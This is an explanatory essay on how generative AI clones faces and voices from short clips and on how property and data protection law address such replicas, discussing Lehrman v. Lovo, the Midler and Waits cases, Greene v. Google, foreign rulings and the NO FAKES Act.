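# Property Rights and Data Protection Rights over Faces and Voices in Generative AI

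## How generative models use faces and voices, and the two kinds of right

A generative model is a computer system that learns patterns from a large collection of text, images or sound and then produces new material of the same kind. Some of these models can imitate a particular person. A current voice model can produce new sentences in someone's voice from a few seconds of their speech, and an image model can use a photograph of someone to show them in a scene that never happened. A digital replica is a realistic imitation that people can recognize as a particular person.

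The law offers people two main ways to control how others use their faces and voices. The ownership approach gives a person an exclusive right over their voice or likeness (their recognisable appearance in a photograph, video or generated image), which they can license and enforce against anyone. Its best-known form is the right of publicity, which lets people in many US states control the commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. The data protection approach limits how others may collect, use and keep information about a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) both take this approach. BIPA covers face scans and voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. How much either approach can help someone depends on what a developer or user has done with that person's face or voice.

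### Four points of use

Generative AI can involve a person's face or voice at four points: when a developer collects recordings or images, when the developer trains a model on them, in the resulting parameters, and in the model's output.

Collection often means web scraping, the automated copying of material from public websites. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, describes scraping as a series of steps in which the developer chooses which sources to visit, copies the data into its own storage, cleans it, and arranges what is left into a usable dataset. Some scrapers keep to a list of sites, but if a scraper follows every link it finds, the developer may know very little about whose data it holds. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark,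 Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice model from the San Francisco company Zyphra, trained on 6.1 million hours of speech from public and private collections. That is nearly 700 years of continuous talk, and 40 hours from a single speaker would make up about one part in 150,000 of it.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A typical training example for ZONOS3-Mini paired a clip of someone speaking, up to a minute long, with the text of something else the same person said in the same recording. The model had to predict how that text sounded, and the training software adjusted the parameters to make the prediction more accurate. Clark and colleagues went through the whole collection ten times. To build the pairs, they first had to work out who was speaking when. Their software measured the voice in short stretches of each recording and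 grouped the stretches that matched, so the measurement of voices begins well before anyone asks for a clone.

Training produces a file of parameters. ZONOS3-Mini has 886 million of them, and the smallest version that passed its developers' quality checks takes up 0.66 gigabytes. That is roughly 100 bytes, or about one line of text, for each hour of training speech, so the file cannot contain a copy of the whole training set. It may still contain pieces of some recordings, as the EDPB warns that a model can memorise and reproduce items from its training data.

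The output is the speech or picture that a user asks for, and it need not repeat anything the person recorded. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, says in its guide *Voice cloning* that a clone captures a representation of a voice rather than a recording, so it can speak sentences the person never spoke.

### Cloning a voice from a short clip

For years, models have been able to imitate people they were not trained on. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described a system at Google that handled speaker identity separately from speech production, using three neural networks trained independently.

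The speaker encoder takes a clip of any length and returns a fixed list of numbers, 256 in this system. That list is the speaker embedding. Jia and colleagues trained the encoder on 36 million short utterances from 18,000 people, without transcripts, and its task was to tell whether two clips came from the same speaker. The closeness of two embeddings *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity,

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

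which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Training pushed clips of one person towards 1 and clips of different people apart. The words spoken and the background noise largely drop out of the embedding, since neither helps to tell speakers apart.

Next, a synthesizer takes the embedding and the text to be spoken and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A vocoder then converts the spectrogram into sound. To clone a new speaker, the user runs a clip of a few seconds through the encoder and passes the resulting embedding to the synthesizer, without changing any of the model's parameters.

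This procedure works even if the speaker was not in the training data. The encoder has processed enough voices to place a new one among them, and the synthesizer can produce speech for any position it receives. The early results were rough. When listeners rated how alike two voices were on a scale from 1 to 5, clones of people outside the training data scored 3.28, and clones of people in it scored 4.22. For comparison, two genuine recordings of the same person scored 4.67, and recordings of two different people of the same gender scored 2.25.

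Much of that gap has since closed. ZONOS3-Mini compresses a clip into 192 numbers. Across 55 sets of test recordings, its clones averaged 81.2 out of 100 for similarity to the reference clip, while other real recordings of the same speakers averaged 73.8. The comparison slightly favors the model because the last stage of training rewarded the same similarity measure, but the model had already reached 79.8 before that stage. Anyone can download the model, and it runs in real time on a phone.

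Some systems can also avoid the classic embedding. ZONOS3-Mini can work directly from the clip's encoded audio, though similarity is somewhat lower (69.8). *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes a system whose developers trained its encoder jointly with the synthesizer, to suit speech production rather than to tell speakers apart. These design choices could matter a good deal under a law that depends on whether somebody has taken measurements that can identify a speaker.

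Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, provide the most direct test of whether the training data matters for cloning a voice. They trained a voice model on a large collection of English speech, then trained it again from scratch without the recordings of ten of the speakers. When given a clip of one of those ten, the original model produced clones that scored 0.708 for similarity to the speaker, and the retrained model's clones scored 0.687. Different people score around 0.17 on the same measure. Each of the ten had contributed only about 20 minutes of speech, so the experiment does not settle how much 40 hours from one person would affect the model. But it shows that deleting a person's recordings, and even retraining without them, does not protect that person against cloning.

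Kim and colleagues did find a way to keep the model from copying the ten speakers, which was to train it further to answer clips of them in random other voices. This cut the similarity to 0.169 and left the rest of the model nearly intact, but the training used recordings of the people it was meant to protect. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, avoid retraining by suppressing the features that identify a particular speaker while the model generates speech. Both remedies depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

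Commercial services offer both quick and thorough voice cloning. ElevenLabs's instant clone trains no custom model and accepts as little as ten seconds of audio in total, although the company recommends one to two minutes. Its professional clone changes a model's parameters, using 30 minutes to three hours of audio. ElevenLabs says its verification step can confirm that the requester was present but cannot guarantee that the recording is theirs. No company can run such a check when someone clones a voice with an open model on a laptop.

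### The same thing with faces

Image systems follow the same division. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) distinguishes methods that train a model further on a few pictures of one person, such as DreamBooth and LoRA, from methods that need no extra training, such as IP-Adapter and InstantID. The training-free methods feed features of the person's face into the model as it generates the picture. These features often come from a face encoder, the counterpart of a speaker encoder. The face encoders in *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) turn a photograph into 512 numbers. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that one generator, Arc2Face, needs only such a list of numbers to produce a picture of the person's face, so anyone who has the list can generate a likeness.

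General-purpose products can do this as well. In the tests in *Beyond Facial Consistency* (2026), GPT-Image-2 preserved a person's identity better than the other commercial systems, with a face similarity score of 0.85 against 0.46 for Qwen-Image. Sound and picture generation are also merging. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), one extra layer and a fairly short round of further training enabled a model that generates video with sound to clone voices. Its clones resembled the speaker more closely than those of five specialist voice systems.

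### What each right consists of

Someone who wants to stop any of these uses needs a right that applies to it. Property rights and data protection rights differ in who holds them, whom they bind, what counts as a breach and what follows a breach.

| | Ownership right | Data protection right |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The person, or someone to whom they have licensed or transferred it, as far as local law allows | The person the information is about |
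| Against whom | Anyone who uses the face or voice | Whoever collects, keeps or otherwise processes the information |
| What breaches it | Use without permission, often only if the use is commercial | Processing without a legal ground, or in breach of the conditions attached to it |
| What follows | A court order to stop, damages, sometimes the user's profits | Orders from a regulator, fines, compensation; under BIPA, damages at a sum fixed by statute |

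An ownership right most naturally applies to the output, because that is where an audience recognises the person. Data protection begins at collection and can apply even if nobody ever hears a clone. Its duties fall mainly on what the GDPR calls the controller, the party that decides why and how the processing happens. According to the EDPB, a firm that scrapes recordings and a firm that later trains on them will usually each be responsible for their own processing. If the scraper merely follows the developer's instructions, the developer is the controller. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a law firm's summary of earlier EDPB guidance, lists erasing part or all of a dataset and retraining the model among the possible consequences of a breach.

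The GDPR, however, does not give people a general power to say no. Private companies that scrape for AI training often rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis that requires no consent. The company must be pursuing a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. But where an ownership right applies, the user has to ask permission first.

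Lawyers have a standard vocabulary for this difference. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) defines an entitlement as the law's decision about whose interest wins when two people's interests conflict, and describes three ways the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's agreement if they pay a price that the state sets. An entitlement is inalienable when the law forbids its transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller.

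A house can come under all three. If a neighbour wants to buy it, the owner can refuse any offer. If the government needs the land for a road, it can take the house and pay the official valuation, even if the owner would have held out for more. If the owner signs a contract to sell the house while drunk, the contract is invalid.

An ownership right over a voice is formally a property rule. In practice it can become a liability rule if the owner learns of the use only afterwards and a court awards money but cannot undo the use, because the user has then in effect bought the voice at a price set by the court. Data protection is harder to classify. Some of its elements are inalienable, such as the GDPR right to withdraw consent, which a person cannot sign away. But where a company can rely on legitimate interest, the person can neither veto the processing nor set a price for it, and in Calabresi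 and Melamed's terms the company holds the entitlement to process the data.

### A narrator in Illinois and in Dublin

For example, a developer might scrape 40 hours of recordings by an audiobook narrator who lives in Illinois and use them to train a general voice model. A stranger might then clone the narrator's voice from a ten-second clip and post three fake endorsements on a video platform.

Now suppose the narrator lives in Dublin. The developer scrapes the same 40 hours for the same purpose, the stranger works from the same ten seconds, and the same three endorsements appear on the platform.

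## The case for owning one's face and voice

The narrator's most obvious complaint about the three fake endorsements is that a stranger took something the narrator had the right to sell. American courts started from a rather different complaint and took about sixty years to accept this one.

### From hurt feelings to a licence fee

In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that judges could already stop newspapers from printing gossip about people, and snapshots of them, without their consent, a practice that had recently begun. Courts had let people block the publication of their private letters, even letters with no market value. Warren and Brandeis concluded that these rulings protected "an inviolate personality" rather than property. On this view, publishing someone's picture without their consent injures them roughly as an insult does.

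In 1902 New York's highest court rejected the claim of Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on some 25,000 posters without asking her. The decision was unpopular, and the next year the legislature passed what are now Sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law. They require written consent before anyone uses a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade, and legislators later added voices. As Rosenthal and Werbin note in a survey of New York cases, the phrase "right of publicity" did not appear for another fifty years. It came from a dispute between chewing gum companies.

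Haelan, a gum maker, had paid baseball players for the exclusive use of their photographs. Its rival Topps signed some of the same players. Topps argued that a player's only right in his picture was the New York right not to have his feelings hurt, which he could waive but not transfer, so Haelan had bought only a promise not to sue. In *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), Judge Jerome Frank disagreed. He held that a player also had a right in the publicity value of his photograph and could grant it exclusively to somebody else. Frank reasoned that actors and ball players "would feel sorely deprived if they no longer received money" for letting advertisers use their faces, and that the right would usually earn them nothing unless they could shut other advertisers out. He thought it immaterial whether the right was called property. The ruling gave a new right to sue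 to Haelan, a company that had bought the players' permission, and one of the three judges declined to join this part of the opinion.

The next year Melville Nimmer, a lawyer at Paramount Pictures, developed Frank's few paragraphs into a doctrine. He showed where existing claims failed performers. Courts often held that celebrities had given up their privacy, and unfair competition law usually required the two sides to be competitors. Nimmer therefore wanted a separate, transferable right, with damages set by the value of the publicity taken. He argued that people deserve the fruits of their work. Everyone would have the right, though unknown people would recover less.

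An advertising dispute extended legal protection to voices. In the 1980s the agency Young & Rubicam asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a Ford commercial, and she refused. The agency had permission to use the song, and it hired one of her former backing singers to sound as much like her as possible. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that, despite such permission, an advertiser who deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice can be breaking California law. A jury then awarded Midler $400,000 against the agency.

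Tom Waits, who refused on principle to do commercials, won more. Frito-Lay's agency had used an imitator of his voice in a radio advertisement for Doritos, and in 1992 the same appeals court upheld $375,000 in compensation, $2 million in punitive damages and his legal fees. The compensation consisted of $100,000 for the market value of his services, $75,000 for damage to his goodwill and future publicity value, and $200,000 for his distress. More than half of it was therefore for the kind of injury that Warren and Brandeis had described.

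### What an owner can do

SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, and the large record companies want a federal right of this kind and have backed the NO FAKES bill, which would create one for digital replicas. They argue first that performers earn their living with their voices and faces, and that a clone competes with the person it copies. A witness for the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, in their case against the voice company Lovo, said that cloning "waters down the actor's product" by making the voice ubiquitous. The former radio host David Greene, who is suing Google in *Greene v. Google* (2026), calls what happened to his voice theft.

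A performer who owns their voice does not have to show, as a defamation claimant must, that anyone said something false or damaged their reputation, because the wrong is the use itself. Anyone who wants to use the voice has to ask first and can be made to pay if they use it without permission. The right also protects performers who will not sell at any price, as Waits's case shows. The owner can sue anyone who used the voice, including businesses they never dealt with.

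Property rights can pass to heirs, while the GDPR covers only living people. Since 2021, New York has protected performers against some digital replicas for forty years after death, and California protects a celebrity's likeness for seventy years after death.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

Two little-known actors, Lehrman and Sage, brought the fullest American test of these arguments against an AI company when they sued Lovo, which sold a text-to-speech service with a menu of voices. Their *Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed in September 2024, opens by observing that the film star Scarlett Johansson is not the only person this has happened to. Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, had to take the actors' account as true at that stage of the case.

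In October 2019 an anonymous user of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, asked Sage to record some scripts. When she asked what they were for, the buyer said they were test scripts for radio advertisements and that nobody outside would hear them. She received $400. The actors say the account belonged to one of Lovo's founders. In May 2020 another anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, offered Lehrman $1,200 for recordings for academic research. At his request, the buyer guaranteed that the recordings would be used for nothing else.

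In July 2023 Lehrman and Sage heard Lehrman's voice on a podcast, reading words he had never recorded. Lovo was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow", apparently the default voice of its software, and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". When their lawyer wrote to the company, it replied that its use was "fully permissioned", that the two voices sold poorly, and that it had taken them down. The actors dispute that it took them down.

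They sued in May 2024 under nearly every law that might apply. Oetken ruled on 10 July 2025.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | A recognisable clone counts as a person's voice |
| Breach of contract | Survived | The chat messages limited what Lovo could do with the recordings |
| New York consumer law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights that it did not have |
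| Copyright in Sage's own recording | Survived | Lovo played part of it to investors |
| Copyright, training | Dismissed, with leave to try again | The complaint never explained what training is |
| Copyright, cloned speech | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not extend to imitations of its sound |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The actors' voices are mainly the service they sell, rather than a brand that identifies it |
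| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no out-of-pocket loss |
| Conversion and unjust enrichment | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces them |

Conversion, the ordinary civil claim for taking someone else's property, failed. The case rested instead on the old privacy statute, which, in a passage Oetken quotes, exists "to protect a person's identity, not merely a property interest". He also noted that New York has no common-law right of publicity, so the right that Frank announced in 1953 as New York law no longer exists there as a separate claim. Lehrman and Sage got the main protections that ownership would give them, a requirement of consent and a claim against an unauthorised seller, without owning anything they could transfer.

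Lovo's main defence was that the living had no protection against digital replicas, because in 2021 New York had added replicas of dead performers to its law but not replicas of the living. The argument had some support. HHR Art Law's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), written before the ruling, also reads the statute as not banning replicas of living people's voices, and cites the US Copyright Office's finding that existing publicity laws often leave some uses of digital replicas uncovered. Oetken answered that legislators had no gap to fill. New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can be a person's "portrait", and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly.

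The time limit was a harder question. New York allows one year from first publication, even if the victim finds out later, and Lovo had been publicly demonstrating its clone of Sage's voice since 2020. That would probably have ended a case about an ordinary advertisement. But the software kept producing new clips in the actors' voices, and Oetken thought it plausible that these counted as fresh publications, though he has not finally decided the point.

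The ruling also shows why a judge might hesitate to strengthen the right. Under the trademark theory, which requires no intent, Oetken could not see what would stop Lehrman from suing a new actor who happened to sound like him. The only way anyone has yet found to prohibit voice clones without also prohibiting natural soundalikes is to ask whether somebody copied on purpose.

The actors' case has since stalled for reasons unrelated to its merits. They filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) called the rewritten training claim "conclusory, speculative, and factually unmoored" from public information. Oetken had set a hearing for 16 June 2026, but Lovo filed for liquidation on 27 May, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). The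 filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, and Oetken stayed the case the next day.

Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities figure presumably includes little or nothing for the lawsuit. The Miami Herald reports that the court lists the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, in which creditors can expect little or nothing. More than two years after suing, Lehrman and Sage have a valuable precedent but no award.

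In principle they could also sue Lovo's subscribers. Oetken wrote that subscribers could be liable under the same statute, and the halt covers only claims against Lovo. But each subscriber would be a separate and probably small defendant, and the one-year limit applies to those claims too.

### Awards in other countries

Courts abroad have awarded damages, though small ones. On 23 April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice artist who had recorded audiobooks for a media company. The company had given her recordings to a software firm, which used them to make a text-to-speech product that reached the public through other businesses' apps. The court held that her right in her voice covers an AI version if listeners can link it to her, and that owning the copyright in the recordings did not entitle the media company to license her voice for AI. It ordered the media company and the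 software firm to pay 250,000 yuan (about $35,000), and the software firm and the operator of an app that used the voice to apologise. The operator owed no damages because it had bought the voice in the ordinary way without knowing of the problem, so a claimant may not be able to collect from every company involved.

The Berlin regional court ruled in August 2025 for Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis. A YouTuber had used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice in two political videos that also promoted an online shop. The YouTuber said he had bought a synthetic voice from a software provider and that the videos were satire. The judges treated the AI imitation like one by a human impersonator and found that viewers would assume Lehmann had agreed to take part. They awarded him €4,000, or €2,000 per video, as the licence fee he could have charged.

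Germany protects the voice as a personality right, which is tied to dignity and not fully transferable, and China's civil code also places it among personality rights. Yet the Berlin judges based the award on what permission would have cost, as Nimmer would have done. This weakens the claim that only property law can make a copier pay.

Indian courts act faster and have mostly not awarded money. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred a list of defendants, some of them unidentified, from using the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice, including through AI. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court made a similar order for the singer Arijit Singh against companies whose tools let anyone sing in his voice. Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and other film stars obtained orders in 2025. These interim orders, made before any trial, often direct platforms and website registrars to take material down.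 For someone whose cloned voice is being used in a fraud, a quick takedown may be worth more than €4,000 a year later. But the people who obtain these orders are famous and can send lawyers to a high court at short notice.

### Who sues, and what they get

Almost everyone in these cases earns a living from a voice or a face, as do the newer American claimants. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports a proposed class action in which Isbell, a Grammy-winning songwriter, and other musicians accuse the music generator Suno of exploiting their identifying attributes. Book narrators are suing Google and Meta over the use of their voices in training, and the companies asked judges in August 2026 to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

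A person without commercial fame can win, at least in New York. In 1984 the state's highest court considered an advertisement for a cellulite product that showed a woman and her small daughter bathing nude, seen from behind with no faces visible. The woman's husband had recognised them, and the court let a jury decide whether others could. The test, which Oetken repeats, is whether the features shown are enough to identify the person. A voice clone of an unknown person would meet it if friends and colleagues recognised the voice, as Lehrman's did. But California's rule for imitated voices came from a case about a famous singer, and an office worker would struggle to meet it.

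A person who wins may still not recover the cost of suing. If damages follow the market price of the voice, they will be low for ordinary people. Sage's recordings sold for $400. Some states set minimum damages, such as $750 in California and $1,000 in Illinois, where the narrator in the earlier example lives. At $400 an hour, $1,000 pays for two and a half hours of a lawyer's time, and the argument over whether Lehrman and Sage could sue at all led to a sixty-page opinion. California also makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, which helps people with strong claims but makes it risky to bring a doubtful one. In Germany the loser also pays, on a fixed scale, which partly explains how people can afford to sue over €4,000.

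Class actions are the usual American way to pursue claims too small to bring alone, and Lehrman and Sage proposed one. But a court has to decide for each voice whether listeners can recognise the clone, so these claims are probably harder to combine than claims about a single act done to everyone.

Defendants often begin by denying that the voice is the claimant's. Lovo did so in July 2024, according to Law360's *Lehrman et al v. Lovo, Inc*, although it had earlier confirmed in a letter that it made both characters from the actors' recordings. Google is now denying a claim by David Greene, a former presenter of NPR's *Morning Edition*. Greene says that the male voice in NotebookLM, a Google product that turns documents into podcast-style conversations, is a copy of his, while Google says that it belongs to a paid professional actor. Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM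 Cloned His Voice* reports that Greene's side cites a forensic analysis with 53–60% confidence, not much better than chance, that Google had trained the voice on his recordings.

Greene has worded his claim so that it does not depend on how Google made the voice. The *Greene v Google LLC et al REMAND order* (2026) quotes his allegation that, "regardless of the precise technical means used", Google deliberately made it sound like his. If that is true, hiring an actor may not be much of a defence for Google, since Young & Rubicam had also hired a real singer. If the resemblance is an accident, Greene should lose, no matter how many of his friends mistook the voice for his. The case will probably depend on what Google's staff asked the actor to do.

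Google also argued that federal copyright law displaced the claims, and it moved the case to federal court (Google, notice of removal, 2026). Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to state court in July, holding that the claims concerned the likeness of the voice in the product's output rather than the recordings used in training (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Google suffers another legal setback*, 2026). A California judge has since rejected Google's attempt to have the case thrown out at the start (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). Two courts, one on each coast, have now let a voice claim against an AI company go forward under state law.

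Madow (1993) raised a more basic objection to the right in *Private Ownership of Public Image*, complaining that its supporters showed "surprisingly little interest in the basic question of justification" and quoting a New York senator's summary of their motives: "They're talking dollars." He worried that publicity rights pay people who are already rich and let them control images that the public has helped to make meaningful. That objection is fair when applied to a film star's face on a T-shirt, but much weaker against Lehrman and Sage. Nobody used their voices to comment on them or to make a joke, and most listeners didn't know who they were. Lovo's customers used the clones because they were cheaper than hiring an actor.

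Property rights may not ensure that performers are paid, because the person who performs is often not the one who licenses. Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* reports a suit by the American Federation of Musicians, which claims that Universal and Warner licensed recordings to two AI companies and gave the players nothing. The labels already hold the rights in those recordings. If people could sell the rights to their voices outright, the buyers could likewise license those voices without paying them. The law professor Jennifer Rothman has long criticised transferable publicity rights for that reason.

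## Ownership statutes written for AI replicas

Lehrman and Sage had to rely on a New York law from 1903. Legislators have since begun to write ownership laws for AI replicas, and the most detailed is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would give every individual a federal property right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Its sponsors reintroduced it on 20 May 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, this was the fourth time the bill had been put forward, after a discussion draft in 2023 and introductions in 2024 and 2025. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the text with a revised version, which is now before the full Senate.

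### What the bill covers

The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of a particular person, living or dead. The definition covers only recordings or images in which the person never performed or appeared, and real performances altered so much that their fundamental character changed. It excludes sampling, remixing and remastering authorised by the copyright holder.

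Under the bill, a digital replica must be highly realistic, which excludes a cartoon of a senator. The person must also be recognisable, a requirement close to the New York test that Oetken applied. The representation has to be computer-generated, so the bill would not have helped Bette Midler or Tom Waits, who were both imitated by human singers.

The bill imposes liability for making an unauthorised replica available to the public, or for distributing a tool for producing unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual". A product counts as such a tool if it is designed mainly for that purpose, if it has little other commercial use, or if its supplier markets it for that purpose.

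Cloning a voice in private or training a model on it is therefore not a violation. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice to call her mother probably hasn't made anything available to the public either, though ordinary fraud law covers the call. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's main sponsors, has presented it as a tool against online scams, but it would help much less against a private call than against a fake endorsement on a video platform.

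Under the bill, people and ordinary companies are liable only if they knew that nobody had authorised the replica, or deliberately avoided finding out. A podcaster who paid for "Kyle Snow" in the belief that Lovo had the rights would owe Lehrman nothing, provided they removed the clips promptly after learning that it did not. Most of Lovo's subscribers, who Oetken thought could be liable under New York law, would probably escape liability under the bill, as the app operator did in Beijing.

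The bill explicitly protects suppliers of general-purpose tools. They are not liable for replicas that other people publish merely because they supplied the software, unless it meets the test for a dedicated cloning tool. ZONOS3-Mini imitates any clip a user gives it and is not designed to copy a particular person, so Zyphra would not be liable for the stranger's use of it on the narrator. A company that sold a model under a singer's name so that customers could sing in his voice would be liable for the replicas they published. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists OpenAI and IBM among the endorsers, and this protection is presumably part of the reason they support the bill.

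Lovo is a harder case. It could argue that its product was primarily a text-to-speech service and that it identified nobody because it sold the voices under invented names. The actors would have a stronger claim over the demonstration clips that Lovo itself published, since it knew whose voices they were. Lovo could still say that it thought its use was "fully permissioned", and a court would have to decide whether it believed that.

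Oetken had worried about a law that let a famous performer sue a newcomer who happened to sound like them. The committee's revision addresses part of this concern. Nobody is liable for publishing a replica if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the person it resembles either has no public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. A coincidental resemblance to someone well known is not exempt. If David Greene sued Google under the bill, Google could not use this defence even if it proved that its NotebookLM voice sounded like his by chance, because Greene presented a national radio programme for years. Google would have to argue that it lacked the knowledge the bill requires for liability, and Greene would answer that it had gained that knowledge from his complaint.

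### Notices and matching copies

The bill classes the new right as intellectual property for the purposes of Section 230 of the Communications Act, which generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. Without that provision, a person could sue whoever uploaded a clone but usually not the site that hosted it.

The bill also gives platforms a narrower protection from liability through notice and takedown, which requires them to remove material after a complaint. A site for user uploads becomes liable only after its registered agent receives a valid notice or a court order, or if the site deliberately avoids receiving one. The notice must identify the person copied, give the location of the material, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that none of the bill's exceptions applies. An electronic signature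 is enough. Search engines, app stores, cloud hosts and advertising networks can join the scheme by registering an agent.

After a valid notice, the platform must remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The bill sets no number of hours. The platform must also take reasonable steps to tell the complainant and the uploader what it has done.

Upload sites must also remove matching copies, which they identify with a digital fingerprint, a code calculated from a file and almost certainly unique to that file. The duty covers only matching copies that users upload after the platform has processed the notice, so each copy already on the site needs its own notice. Fingerprints are also easy to evade if they are too exact. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, trimming half a second from the clip or compressing it again produces a completely different code. The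 bill lets platforms choose a method that tolerates such changes but does not require one.

A fingerprint of an old clip will not match a new sentence in the same cloned voice. The stranger in the narrator's case can make another endorsement in seconds, and the narrator then has to find it and send the platform another notice with its location. Platforms have no duty to look for replicas beyond this matching.

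The narrator would at least have a way to learn who the stranger is. Someone who has sent a valid notice can ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the uploader. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue it without a judge reviewing the merits of the complaint.

### What a claimant can recover

A winning claimant receives either their actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the use, or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The claimant does not have to prove a loss to get the fixed sum, which is called statutory damages.

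| Defendant | For each work containing an unauthorised replica | For each dedicated cloning tool |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A company or other body that is not an online service | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the notice rules | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| An online service that made no such effort | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 | $750,000 |

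The stranger would owe the narrator $15,000 for the three fake endorsements, compared with the $1,000 minimum in Illinois's publicity law. A platform that had ignored the notice rules would reach the $750,000 maximum for a single clip after 150 displays, so the three clips could cost it $2.25 million. The smallest award in the table is more than twelve times what Sage received for her recordings.

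For claims like these, legal costs matter as much as the size of the award. A losing defendant must pay the claimant's legal fees, but a losing claimant pays the defendant's only if the court finds that they sued in bad faith. California's loser-pays rule does not protect claimants this way. Claimants have three years to sue from when they discovered the violation or should have discovered it, whereas New York allows one year from first publication. Courts may add punitive damages for malicious or knowing violations.

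None of this helps if the defendant cannot pay. Lovo's declared assets of $245,224 would have covered at most nine works at $25,000 each, assuming no one else was paid first.

A record company that has an exclusive contract with a recording artist may also sue over a replica of that artist's voice. The bill does not require the artist to agree to the suit.

### After death

When the person dies, the right passes to their heirs, who can sell it outright, which a living person cannot do. It lasts for ten years after death and can be renewed for five years at a time, up to seventy years after death. To renew, the holder has to show authorised public use of the voice or likeness during the last two years of the current period and file a notice with the Copyright Office.

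In the committee's version, keeping a recording or film on sale counts as authorised public use if the person is readily identifiable in it. A singer's estate can therefore renew the right twelve times by leaving the old albums on a streaming service. A schoolteacher's family will usually have no public use to show, so their right lapses after ten years, even though the bill formally gives everyone the same right.

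The right also covers people who died before the bill becomes law. Holders of rights in someone who died at least ten years before then get a short period to register, if they can show recent use.

### The free-speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, opposes the whole design. Trendacosta (2026) argues on its behalf in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the privacy harms that AI replicas cause.

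The sponsors first point to the list of exceptions. People may use a replica without permission in a genuine news, public affairs or sports report if it is relevant to the report. They may also use one in a documentary or biographical work, even a partly fictional one, as long as it does not give the false impression that the person took part. Other exceptions cover "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", fleeting uses, and advertisements for exempt works. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit material. Nonprofit libraries have a separate exclusion, as do accredited nonprofit colleges and schools acting without a commercial purpose.

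This list is fairly generous, but a platform has to apply it quickly, to many clips, and at its own financial risk. Suppose a comedian posts a realistic AI video of a senator singing about his donors, and the senator's office sends a notice. If the platform wrongly takes the video down, the bill gives the comedian no claim against the platform. If it leaves the video up and a court later decides that the video was not bona fide satire, the platform owes at least $25,000 and the senator's legal fees.

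The bill reduces a platform's liability for a mistake only if the platform reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. A realistic satirical video is plainly a digital replica, so reasonably believing that it was satire does not reduce the platform's liability. A cautious platform will therefore remove such a video.

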